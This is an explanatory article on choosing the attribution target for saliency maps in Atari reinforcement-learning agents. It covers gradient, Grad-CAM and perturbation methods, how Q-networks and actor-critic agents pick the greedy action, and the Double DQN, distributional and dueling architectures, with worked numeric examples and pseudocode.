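# Which output a saliency map explains in reinforcement learning: the greedy action and the values behind it

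## Saliency maps, action values and policies

A saliency map, or heatmap, is a picture that shows how much each part of a neural network's input mattered to a chosen output. If a network classifies a photograph as a dog, the map might be bright on the dog's face and dark on the grass. Researchers developed the methods described below for image classifiers, mostly between 2013 and 2016, and soon applied them to reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Most of the work on reinforcement learning dates from 2016 to 2022 and used agents that play Atari 2600 video games.

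A network usually computes many numbers at once. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used a classifier with 1,000 outputs, one score for each class of object, to make its saliency maps. A saliency map shows how a single number, called the *attribution target*, depends on the input. Every method needs a target, whether it computes that number's gradient or measures how much the number changes.

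Changing the target can change the map, even when the image and the network stay the same. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Grad-CAM* with a photograph of a cat and a dog. Their method highlighted only the cat when the target was the network's cat score, and only the dog when it was the dog score. Some older methods gave nearly the same map for both targets, so how much the target affects the map also depends on the method.

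### Three ways to compute a map

The oldest of the three families uses the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues start from a classifier simple enough to read directly, a linear one, whose score for class $c$ is $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$. Each pixel of the image $I$ has its own weight, and the size of the weight is the pixel's importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to any particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score:

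$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}, \qquad M_{ij} = |w_{ij}|$$

$M_{ij}$ is the brightness of the map at row $i$ and column $j$. For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues take the largest magnitude among the colour channels. One backward pass through the network gives the whole map. The score is highly sensitive to very small changes in a bright pixel, but that pixel does not necessarily account for much of the score.

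The choice of target also mattered in a related experiment in the same paper, where Simonyan and colleagues generated images that a class would score highly. They maximised the raw score $S_c$ rather than the probability the network derives from it. A class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, and maximising it produced poor images.

Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju and colleagues, works further inside the network. A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, also called channels, each of them a coarse grid that records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Write $A^k$ for the $k$-th feature map, $y$ for the target and $Z$ for the number of cells in the grid. Then

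$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The first formula computes a channel's weight by averaging the gradient of the target over that channel. The second multiplies each channel by its weight and adds up the results, and the ReLU function replaces negative totals with zero. For example, if two channels have weights 0.5 and −0.2, a cell where their values are 2 and 1 scores 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 and shows up on the map. A cell where their values are 0 and 3 comes to −0.6, so it stays dark. Selvaraju and colleagues used ReLU because they wanted only the evidence in favour of the class. The map is as coarse as the layer (14 × 14 cells in the classifiers they used), and software then stretches it over the image. They also point out that $y$ can be any differentiable quantity in the network, not just a class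 score, so the method can be applied to actions as well.

Perturbation methods do without gradients. They hide or blur a part of the input, run the network again, and compare the target before and after:

$$S(i) = f(x) - f(x^{(i)})$$

Here $f$ is the target, $x$ is the original input and $x^{(i)}$ is the input with region $i$ altered. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the network's probability for the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball".

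A grey square brings edges and a colour of its own into the picture, and the network may react to those. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, therefore blurred a small region instead:

$$\Phi(I,i,j) = I \odot (1 - M) + A(I) \odot M$$

$A(I)$ is a blurred copy of the frame (not Grad-CAM's feature maps), $M$ is a soft round mask centred on the pixel $(i,j)$, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The blurred copy dominates near the centre of the mask, and the frame is unchanged far from it. In the game Pong, blurring the ball makes its position less certain. Greydanus and colleagues did this at every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80 × 80 frame, so each map took 256 extra runs of the network. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

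They accepted this drawback because changing a frame along the gradient tends to produce images that don't look like real frames, and because they found gradient maps of Atari agents hard to read. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) partly disagreed in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*. They also found plain gradients noisy, but they got their steadiest maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Both groups judged the maps largely by eye.

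### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning has its own vocabulary for what a network computes. At each time step the agent is in a *state* $s$, which for an Atari agent means what has recently been on the screen. It picks an *action* $a$, such as moving the joystick left, and receives a *reward* $r$, a number that in these games comes from the change in score. The agent's aim is a large total of future rewards, with later ones counting for less. This total is the *discounted return*:

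$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Greydanus and colleagues trained their agents with $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. It may name one action outright or give each action a probability. Three further quantities measure how good a situation or a choice is under a policy, and François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define them as follows:

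$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid s_t = s, \pi]$$

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a, \pi]$$

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

The *state value* $V$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows its policy. The *Q-value* is the expected return if the agent first takes any given action $a$ and then follows the policy. The *advantage* is the Q-value minus the state value, and it measures how much better or worse $a$ is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. Some networks subtract the average Q-value of all the actions instead of $V$. In practice an agent has only estimates of these quantities, and a saliency map explains the estimate, even if it is wrong.

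Q-values and advantages can be very different in size. Late in a game that is going well, every action may have a high Q-value, because the agent will get plenty of reward whichever one it takes, while the advantages are all close to zero. If the policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value, $V(s)$ equals that value, so the chosen action has an advantage of exactly zero and every other action has an advantage of zero or less.

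### Two kinds of agent

The first kind learns Q-values and acts on them. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the *deep Q-network*, a convolutional network that takes the screen as input and outputs one Q-value for each available action. Earlier designs took the action as an input along with the state, so they needed a separate run for every action, while the deep Q-network computes all the values in a single run. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, called the *greedy action*, except for a small share of random moves.

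Training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action available in the next state, $s'$. The second term comes from the network itself, so the target changes as the network learns. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, published by the same group in 2015, applied one such design to 49 games and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them.

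Scores vary widely from game to game, so Mnih and colleagues changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training. The agent's Q-values are therefore not in game points, which affects what a saliency map of a Q-value means. In Breakout, for example, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, a seven-point brick gives the agent the same reward as a one-point brick.

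The second kind is the *actor-critic* agent. The best-known version for Atari is A3C, from *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Its network usually has two outputs that share all the earlier layers. The actor is the policy: it produces a raw score, or *logit*, $z_a$ for each action, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities,

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_{b} e^{z_b}}$$

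The critic in an A3C network outputs a single number, the estimate of $V(s)$. The network has no output for the Q-value of an action, so an explanation of why the agent moved left has to use that action's logit or probability.

The deep Q-network and A3C are old by the standards of the field, but they are still the ones people learn from. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers, uses them as its two examples of deep reinforcement learning.

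### One frame of Breakout

A raw Atari frame measures 210 × 160 pixels, with a 128-colour palette. Mnih and colleagues converted it to greyscale, shrank it to 110 × 84 and cropped it to an 84 × 84 square around the playing area. A single frame cannot show which way a ball is moving, so they stacked the last four frames. The input is therefore 84 × 84 × 4, or 28,224 numbers.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives code for a typical network of this type. Three convolutional layers reduce the picture to grids of 20 × 20, 9 × 9 and 7 × 7 cells, and two fully connected layers turn the last grid into one number per action. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a game that uses the whole joystick has 18 actions. Breakout has four: left, right, fire (which launches the ball) and do nothing.

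These sizes limit what a map can show. Grad-CAM on the last layer of such a network gives 49 cells, each covering a block of 12 × 12 pixels, in a game whose ball is a pixel or two wide. That may be one reason Rosynski and colleagues got their best Grad-CAM results from the first convolutional layer. Grad-CAM also produces a single map for all four frames, and in their Breakout pictures it highlights the ball's earlier positions as well as the current one. Their gradient maps, which have separate values for each frame, mostly showed the ball's latest position.

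Suppose now that the ball is coming down to the left of the paddle. With invented numbers, the two kinds of agent might put out something like this:

| Action | Q-network: Q-value | Q-network: advantage | Actor-critic: probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3.4 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Do nothing | 3.1 | −0.3 | 0.12 |
| Fire | 3.1 | −0.3 | 0.12 |
| Right | 2.8 | −0.6 | 0.06 |

The Q-network's policy is greedy, so its state value is 3.4, the Q-value of moving left. The actor-critic agent also outputs a state value, say 3.3. Both agents would most likely move left, but the attribution target could be any number in the table, either state value, a logit, or the gap of 0.3 between moving left and the next-best action.

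The choice makes a visible difference. Greydanus and colleagues drew two maps for each frame, one for the actor and one for the critic:

$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert z(I) - z(I') \rVert^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(V(I) - V(I')\big)^2$$

$I'$ is the frame after blurring and $z$ is the list of all the logits, which gave sharper maps than the probabilities did. In Breakout, the trained actor's map was concentrated on the ball and the paddle. The critic's map highlighted the upper left of the wall, where the agent was about to dig a tunnel that lets the ball bounce around behind the bricks and score quickly. Across the games, the regions that mattered most to the actor were generally very different from those that mattered to the critic.

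Neither map explains "left", though. $S_V$ concerns the state as a whole, and $S_\pi$ pools the changes in all four logits, so a bright spot could mean that the blur lowered the logit for left or that it raised the logit for right. Squaring also removes the sign of each change. Blurring could even raise all four logits by the same amount, which would leave every probability unchanged and still produce a bright spot.

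One of the agents Rosynski and colleagues studied was a dueling network, which computes a state value and a set of advantages in separate branches, then adds them into Q-values. They drew saliency maps for each branch as well as for the final output. A map for a photograph of a dog usually explains the output for the label "dog". The Breakout frame has no label, so whoever makes the map has to choose which of these outputs to explain.

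## Why the agent's own choice takes the place of a label

Most authors explain the output for the action that the agent ranks highest. With a classifier, the training labels can determine which output to explain, because they give the correct class of every picture. An Atari agent learns from frames, actions and rewards, which don't include a label for the correct action, so the choice has to be based on the agent's own outputs. People usually want to know why the agent did what it did, so the obvious output to explain is the one for the action it prefers.

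Rewards can't serve as labels because a reward only scores the action the agent took. If the agent in Breakout moves left and gets no reward, we still don't know whether moving right would have been better. Mnih and colleagues also point out that the reward may arrive thousands of time steps after the action.

The number that training moves a Q-value towards looks more like a label. In the Breakout frame above, moving left has a Q-value of 3.4. Suppose the agent moves left, receives no reward, and reaches a frame where its highest Q-value is 3.5. With $\gamma = 0.99$, training moves the value of "left" towards 0 + 0.99 × 3.5 = 3.465. This step gives no such number for the other three actions, and the 3.5 is itself an estimate by the network (or, in later designs, by an older copy of it). If that estimate is too high, so is 3.465. In supervised learning, by contrast, people fix the labels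 before training begins. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says Q-learning looks like supervised learning with labels that the agent generates, but that the comparison shouldn't be taken too far, since the agent's behaviour also determines which frames it learns from.

### From class to action

Two papers adapted Grad-CAM to A3C agents by replacing the class score in its first formula with the logit $z_a$ of the agent's chosen action, leaving the rest of the formula unchanged. De la Cruz, Du and Taylor (2018), in *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write that "the target class can be considered as the action a taken" under the agent's current policy. Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, call $a$ the "predicted action" and leave the critic's output for future work.

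Both groups also changed the end of the calculation. De la Cruz and colleagues couldn't interpret the original maps for their A3C agents, so they applied ReLU to each channel's weight instead of to the weighted total. Suppose again that two channels have weights 0.5 and −0.2, with values of 2 and 6 in some cell. The original total is 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the cell is dark. With the change, the second channel's weight becomes 0 and the cell scores 1.0. A region can therefore be bright even if, on balance, it counts against the action. Weitkamp and colleagues replaced ReLU with ELU, a similar function that shrinks negative totals instead of setting them to zero.

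Researchers have also explained the agent's own choice using other methods and for other kinds of agent. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) studied a Q-network that plays its highest-rated action. It used layer-wise relevance propagation to explain how the network decides which action to take. This method divides a network's output among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. In *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development*, Luo, Green and colleagues (2018) made saliency maps for the probability of the action a simulated drone took, even when the drone had drawn an unlikely action at random. Saulières's survey presents saliency maps in general as explanations of why an agent chose an action $a$ in a state $s$.

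The practice has since spread to robots, whose actions are often lists of continuous numbers rather than choices from a fixed set. *STAR* (2026) reduces such an output to a single number by measuring its length along its own direction, and holds that direction fixed while computing the gradient. For example, the output (3, 4) has direction (0.6, 0.8) and a score of 5. With that direction fixed, a change in the image that turned the output into (3, 5) would raise the score to 5.8. The map shows which parts of the image support the movement the policy selected.

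### The predicted class and the true class

People who have labels often don't use them as targets for saliency maps, so the lack of a label in reinforcement learning matters less than it may seem. Simonyan and colleagues drew their published maps for the class their network ranked highest, on randomly chosen test images. The network's first choice was wrong for 39.7% of the images in a separate validation set, so maps made this way will quite often explain a mistake. For an object localization contest, they made a map for each of the network's five highest-ranked classes. Zeiler and Fergus did use the label, measuring the probability of the correct class.

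A saliency map for a classifier can reasonably explain either the predicted class or the correct one, but the two maps answer different questions. If a network labels a photograph of a wolf "dog", the map for "dog" shows what led to the mistake, and the map for "wolf" shows what evidence the network found for the right answer. Similarly, someone who asks why an agent moved left needs a map for "left", even if every Atari frame is labeled with the correct action. Without such labels, a map for the correct action isn't an option, but whether the greedy action is the right target still depends on the question.

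The target can also be the whole output instead of a single action. Greydanus and colleagues pooled the changes in all the logits, as described above. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) studied how much agents rely on objects such as the ball or the paddle, and how this changes during training. Their relevance propagation starts from all the outputs, so in a Q-network every action's value contributes. They then keep the neurons in the last hidden layer that account for 90% of the relevance, make a map for each neuron, and add up the results for each object. This method suits questions about what the agent relies on in general, but it doesn't explain any particular move.

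Beylier and colleagues also note that saliency maps lack a ground truth, meaning nobody knows what the correct map looks like. This problem is separate from the missing action label, and classifiers have it too. Knowing that a photograph shows a dog doesn't reveal which pixels the network used to recognise it.

### When the right action is known

People can supply labels for some actions. De la Cruz and colleagues recorded a non-expert playing six Atari games, trained a classifier to predict the person's action from the frame, using the recorded actions as "ground truth labels", and started A3C agents from the classifier's weights. The labels were not very good. In Breakout the person scored between 26 and 59 points, while the agents that started from this classifier later averaged about 400. The person also did nothing in most frames, because the ball is often travelling away from the paddle.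 If the trained agent chose a different action from the person in some frame, the agent's choice may well have been the right one.

A strong agent can supply labels too. Greydanus and colleagues used one in an experiment on agents that play well for the wrong reasons. They encoded an expert agent's most probable action in each frame as a row of "hint pixels" at the top of the picture. They then trained new agents, by supervised learning, to predict the expert's policy. These agents could read the answer off the hint. Control agents were trained the same way but with random hint pixels, so they had to learn from the game itself. After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play.

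In all three games tested, the saliency maps distinguished the two kinds of agent by showing that those with useful hints relied on the hint pixels. Greydanus and colleagues also showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout and asked which had the more robust strategy. Without saliency maps, 15 students chose the agent that relied on the hints and 11 chose the control agent. With the maps, 8 chose the agent that relied on the hints and 18 chose the control agent. Five couldn't tell in either case.

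Every frame in this experiment had an action label, but the maps showed the pooled change in the agent's own logits, as in the rest of the paper, instead of using the label as their target. The label was useful because the researchers had put it in a known place, so they knew which pixels a good map should highlight if the agent read the hints. This gave them a partial ground truth for the map, which ordinary frames don't have.

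The label was also another agent's preferred action. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the hint as a feature correlated with the optimal action. "Correlated" is accurate because the expert was strong but nobody had shown that its choices were optimal.

The most reliable labels come from problems with a known solution, such as a chess puzzle with one winning move or a task small enough to solve exactly. If a program keeps a separate Q-value for every state and action and updates them repeatedly, the values converge to the optimal ones. Mnih and colleagues explain that this is impractical for Atari, which has far too many states, but it works in a short corridor. Suppose an exit one step to the left gives a reward of 0.5, an exit two steps to the right gives a reward of 1, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Going left is worth 0.5 and going right is worth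 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the correct action is right. If a network estimates 0.6 for left and 0.55 for right, its greedy action is wrong. A map for "left" shows what the network's estimate for its chosen action depends on, and a map for "right" shows this for the action it undervalued.

Even a perfect player can't always supply a unique label. Pong has six actions, but Weitkamp and colleagues point out that three are redundant because pressing the fire button does nothing, with or without a movement. Each useful move therefore has two equally correct labels, each with its own output in the network.

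### What a map cannot show without a label

A saliency map can show what an agent's choice depended on, but without a label there is no given correct action to compare that choice with. Researchers can collect every picture a classifier got wrong and look at the maps, whereas no such list exists for an Atari agent. Weitkamp and colleagues instead looked at the last few frames before an agent died and used their own knowledge of the game to judge what it should have done.

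In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The agent that Weitkamp and colleagues studied never learned to do this. In the frames before one death from lack of oxygen, the maps showed no strong highlight on the oxygen bar, and the researchers suggest that the agent may never have connected an empty bar with the end of the game. That is plausible, but the maps explain the actions the agent chose, so the oxygen bar could be dark on them and still affect the logit for moving up. A map for "up" would test this more directly, and the researchers knew enough about the game to choose that action.

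In BeamRider, a shooting game, the agent has three torpedoes, the only weapon that can destroy one type of enemy. The maps highlighted the display of remaining torpedoes even in frames where the agent chose an action that wouldn't fire one. Weitkamp and colleagues concluded that their agents had not learned to use torpedoes properly. Much of the evidence for this is that the agents fired all three at the start of a level and then carried on without them. A bright region on the map shows that the torpedo display influenced the choice, but someone who knows the game has to decide whether it was a good time to fire.

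A label would also make agents easier to compare, because it would keep the target the same. Weitkamp and colleagues compared fully trained agents with partly trained ones. In Pong, the fully trained agent won every game 21–0, while the partly trained agent's average margin was about 15 points. To avoid favouring either agent, they used frames from games one of the researchers had played. In several Pong frames, the partly trained agent's map was concentrated on the ball, which the agent was following upwards. The fully trained agent mostly seemed to wait in position for a shot it had learned to repeat. However, each map explains the action its own agent preferred, so where the agents preferred different actions, the maps differ in their target as well as in the network.

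The same problem affects an experiment by de la Cruz and colleagues, who ran three networks on the same frames: an untrained agent, the classifier trained on human play, and the finished agent. In Pong and Breakout, the classifier's maps highlighted mainly the paddles, while the finished agent's maps followed the ball. De la Cruz and colleagues take this as a change in what the network had learned, and training probably does account for much of it. But each map explained the action its own network chose, so some of the difference could come from comparing a map for "up" with a map for "down". Drawing all three maps for the finished agent's action would have removed that doubt without anyone needing to know the correct action.

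### Training a simpler model on the agent's choices

Some researchers train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to copy the agent, using the agent's actions as labels. They then study the surrogate. It might be a small decision tree, which has a few if-then rules that a person can follow by hand.

SILVER, a method that Li, Siddique and Cao introduced in 2025, uses Shapley values to build surrogates. Shapley values divide a policy's output among the features of a state by averaging what each feature adds over every possible order of revealing them. Suppose the probability of "left" is 0.3 when neither the ball's nor the paddle's position is known, 0.5 with only the ball, 0.4 with only the paddle, and 0.8 with both. The ball adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.3. The paddle's is 0.2. This calculation also needs a target, here the probability of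 "left".

The original SILVER grouped states with similar Shapley values into clusters, assumed that each cluster corresponded to an action, and inferred the labels from the distances between clusters. That can work for tasks with two actions, such as balancing a pole on a cart. With more actions, a state may lie close to several clusters, and the inferred label may differ from what the agent would do. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, therefore kept the clusters but changed how states are labelled. They find one state on the boundary between each pair of clusters and label it with the action the trained policy chooses. This gives 36 labelled states for the nine actions of Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for the 18 actions of Road Runner.

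*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) drops the boundary states. It runs the trained policy for 1,000 episodes in each environment, records every state the policy visits and the action it takes there, and trains the surrogate on these pairs. A related method, in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), trains a network to draw saliency maps from states and actions. Its training signal also comes from the agent. The method hides parts of a frame according to each map, then runs the agent on the result to get new action probabilities.

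Qian, Guo and Zhao treat the original policy as the ground truth and measure *fidelity*, the share of states in which the surrogate picks the same action:

$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbf{1}\{\pi_{\text{surrogate}}(s) = \pi_{\text{agent}}(s)\}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the two actions match and 0 when they don't, and $|S|$ is the number of states tested. "Ground truth" here means only what the agent did. In both Atari games, one of Qian and colleagues' agents took the same action throughout the recorded play. A surrogate can match such an agent perfectly by always giving that action, so they rightly treat these results as uninformative.

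The difference between copying the agent and acting well is clearer in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which the agent has to land a spacecraft. A decision-tree surrogate of a deep Q-network agreed with the agent in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return. A logistic regression surrogate agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of the agent's return, so at least some of the actions it chose differently must have been better than the agent's. Qian and Zhao found a similar case in Road Runner, where a decision tree matched a deep Q-network in only 54.7% of states and still slightly outscored it.

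## Reading the greedy action off a value network or a dueling network

A deep Q-network outputs one number per action, so finding the greedy action mostly means finding the largest number in a short list. The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Give the network the same input the agent received, with exploration switched off.
2. Take the action with the highest Q-value.
3. Note that action's index (its position in the list of outputs) and keep it fixed.
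4. Make the saliency map for a chosen number at that index, such as the Q-value.

For a perturbation method and the Q-value, this comes to

$$a^* = \arg\max_a Q(x,a), \qquad S(i) = Q(x,a^*) - Q(x^{(i)},a^*)$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is again the input with region $i$ altered.

Atari agents often keep making some random moves in tests, as they do in training. Researchers call the share of random moves ε and such a policy *ε-greedy*. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, tested most of their agents with ε = 0.05, so about one move in twenty was random, and a tuned version with ε = 0.001. A log of the agent's moves can therefore include actions that weren't greedy, so it is safer to find the greedy action by running the network again. Some later networks explore by adding random noise to their own weights, and that noise should be set to zero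 first.

A saliency map must also be computed on the stack of frames the network received when it chose the action. In these experiments the agent chose an action once every four frames and repeated it in between, so it made no choice at three out of four frames in a recorded video.

It is easy to translate an output's index into the wrong joystick movement, and the heatmap would look just as plausible with the wrong caption. In a Breakout network with four actions, output 3 (counting from zero) means "left". Some researchers instead train on the full set of 18 joystick actions in every game, and output 3 then means "right".

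### Why the index stays fixed

In the Breakout frame above, "left" has a Q-value of 3.4 and "right" has 2.8. Suppose blurring the ball lowers "left" to 3.0 and raises "right" to 3.4. With the index fixed on "left", the blurred region scores 3.4 − 3.0 = 0.4. If the program took the highest Q-value again after the blur, it would subtract the new 3.4 for "right" from the original 3.4 for "left" and get zero. The ball would be dark on the map even though blurring it reversed the agent's choice.

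Gradient methods are less prone to this mistake. If one action's Q-value is strictly higher than the rest, it remains the highest after a small enough change to the image, so the gradient of the highest Q-value equals the gradient of $Q(x,a^*)$. The index of the greedy action is no use as a target because it is a whole number that stays constant until it jumps, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists.

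*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) discusses a Ms. Pac-Man frame in which the agent chose to go right. A gradient map of the Q-value gave some idea of where the important pixels were, but didn't make clear which objects mattered or why the agent went right. The paper therefore also measured how the Q-value changed when a whole object was removed from the frame. If the Q-value rose, the object was considered "bad" for the agent. This interpretation is valid only if the Q-values before and after the removal are for the same action.

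### Double Q-learning

The Ms. Pac-Man agent was a *Double DQN*, a version of the deep Q-network that van Hasselt and colleagues introduced to stop it from overrating actions. The overrating occurs because the training rule uses the highest estimated action value, which usually has a large positive error when the actions are equally good. If the errors of $m$ equally good actions are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by $(m-1)/(m+1)$ on average, which is 0.6 for four actions and about 0.89 for 18. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that the ordinary deep Q-network overestimated values in all 49 games they tested.

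Choosing the action with the highest estimated value tends to select an estimate that is too high, which affects how to read a saliency map of that value. If every estimate were too high by the same amount, the greedy action would stay the same, but the errors usually differ between actions and so can change which action is greedy.

Double DQN changes how the network learns. Both versions keep an older copy of the network, which they refresh every so often (every 10,000 steps in the original design), and use it to compute the number that training aims at. Suppose the two sets of weights give these values in the next frame:

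| Action | Current network | Older copy |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Right | 3.2 | 3.6 |

With no reward and $\gamma = 0.99$, the ordinary version uses the copy's highest value, so its target is 0.99 × 3.6 = 3.564. Double DQN selects the action with the highest value in the current network, "left", and uses the copy's value for that action, so its target is 0.99 × 3.3 = 3.267. An action's overestimate now spreads only if the action has the highest value in the current network and also a high value in the copy.

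None of this happens when the agent acts. François-Lavet and colleagues note that a Double DQN agent still chooses its actions using the current weights, as an ordinary DQN agent does, so the four steps apply unchanged. It does matter which weights a saved file contains, because in the example the current network's greedy action is "left" and the older copy's is "right".

A recent method with a similar name does change the procedure. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, point out that the older copy still resembles the current network, so Double DQN keeps some of the overestimation. They train two sets of Q-values, each of which helps to compute the other's training targets. In the standard design the two sets share all the hidden layers and have separate outputs. The new method beat Double DQN in 47 of 57 Atari games. During training the agent explores around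 the greedy action for the average of the two:

$$\bar Q(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{2}Q_1(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{2}Q_2(s,a)$$

If $Q_1$ gives "left" 3.4 and "do nothing" 3.0, while $Q_2$ gives them 2.8 and 3.1, the averages are 3.1 and 3.05. The greedy action is "left", although $Q_2$ alone would choose "do nothing". A saliency map of $Q_2$ for "left" would explain only one of the two values averaged to score that action.

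### Networks that output a distribution of returns

Other agents estimate the probability of each possible return instead of only the average return. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) introduced the best-known agent of this type, usually called C51 because it uses 51 fixed values to cover the range of returns. For each action, the network outputs a probability for each of these values. The distribution describes the randomness of the game and of the agent's later moves, not the uncertainty in the network's estimate.

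Bellemare and colleagues define the greedy policy as the one that maximises the expected return, so the first job is to turn each distribution into an average. If $z_i$ are the fixed values and $p_i(s,a)$ are their probabilities, the formula, which *ES-C51* (2025) writes out for a variant of the same agent, is

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i z_i\, p_i(s,a)$$

*On Practical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the training algorithm in the same order, with the sum over returns inside the search for the best action. An example with three possible returns shows why the order matters:

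| Action | Return 0 | Return 5 | Return 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 5.5 |

The greedy action is "right". A program that chose the action with the largest raw output would return "left" because of the 0.6, which is the probability of getting nothing.

The same table contains more values to explain than an ordinary Q-network outputs. A map of the average for "right" is a map of its Q-value, but a map could also show which parts of the frame affect the 0.2 probability of a zero return. François-Lavet and colleagues mention that such networks make it possible to build agents that take risk into account. An agent that cared mostly about reaching a return of 10 would go left here. A map for that agent should start from the rule it uses to choose, because the action with the highest average may be the wrong one to explain.

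In pseudocode, the procedure for all these networks is:

```
function q_values(x):
    out = network(x)                    # exploration off, current weights
    if out contains return distributions:
        return [sum of z[i] * out[a][i] over i, for each action a]
    if the agent acts on the average of several Q-functions:
        return the average of their outputs
    return out

best    = argmax(q_values(x))           # once, on the unaltered input
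target  = function(x2): q_values(x2)[best]
heatmap = saliency(target, x)
```

To explain a different number for the same action, only the `target` line has to change.

### The dueling network

*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) starts from the observation that in many states the agent's choice of action hardly matters. In the driving game Enduro, steering left or right only matters when a collision is close. The agent still needs to know how good its situation is, because training uses the value of each state to estimate the value of the state before it.

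The dueling network begins with the same three convolutional layers as an ordinary deep Q-network and then splits into two streams, each with a fully connected layer of 512 units. The *value stream* outputs a single number, $V(s)$, and the *advantage stream* outputs one number per action, $A(s,a)$. A final step with no weights of its own combines them into Q-values. The network has the same inputs and outputs as any other Q-network, so the pseudocode above and the usual training methods work on it without changes. Training needs no separate targets for the state value or the advantages.

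Wang and colleagues first tested the dueling network in a small maze of corridors whose exact Q-values they could compute. With five actions, it learned about as fast as an ordinary network. When they added actions that did nothing, for a total of 10 or 20, it learned faster than the ordinary one. On Atari, it outscored an ordinary network of similar size in 43 of 57 games.

Newer experiments have not repeated that success. In *An Analysis of Action-Value Temporal-Difference Methods That Learn State Values*, Daley, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) found neither design clearly better on five simplified Atari games. In *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026) ran both on all 57 full games with modern training settings, and the dueling network did no better than the ordinary one. They suggest that its benefits may have been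 easier to see with older settings, though they didn't tune it enough to be sure.

### A toy dueling network

A network small enough to work out by hand makes the next steps easier to follow. It has two inputs, $x_1$ for the score and $x_2$ for the ball's position, which is positive when the ball is to the left of the paddle and negative when it is to the right. There are three actions: left, stay and right. The two streams compute

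$$V = 10x_1 + x_2, \qquad A(\text{left}) = x_2, \quad A(\text{stay}) = 0, \quad A(\text{right}) = -x_2$$

At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, the value stream gives 10.5 and the advantage stream gives 0.5, 0 and −0.5.

The definition of the advantage suggests simply adding them:

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a)$$

This gives Q-values of 11, 10.5 and 10. But a value stream of 3 and advantages of 8, 7.5 and 7 would give the same Q-values, as would adding any constant to $V$ and subtracting it from every advantage. Three Q-values can't determine four unknown numbers, so the value and advantages are *unidentifiable*. The training loss depends only on the Q-values, so it is the same for every such combination, and there is no reason to expect the value stream to output the state value. Wang and colleagues also report that networks with this plain sum performed poorly.

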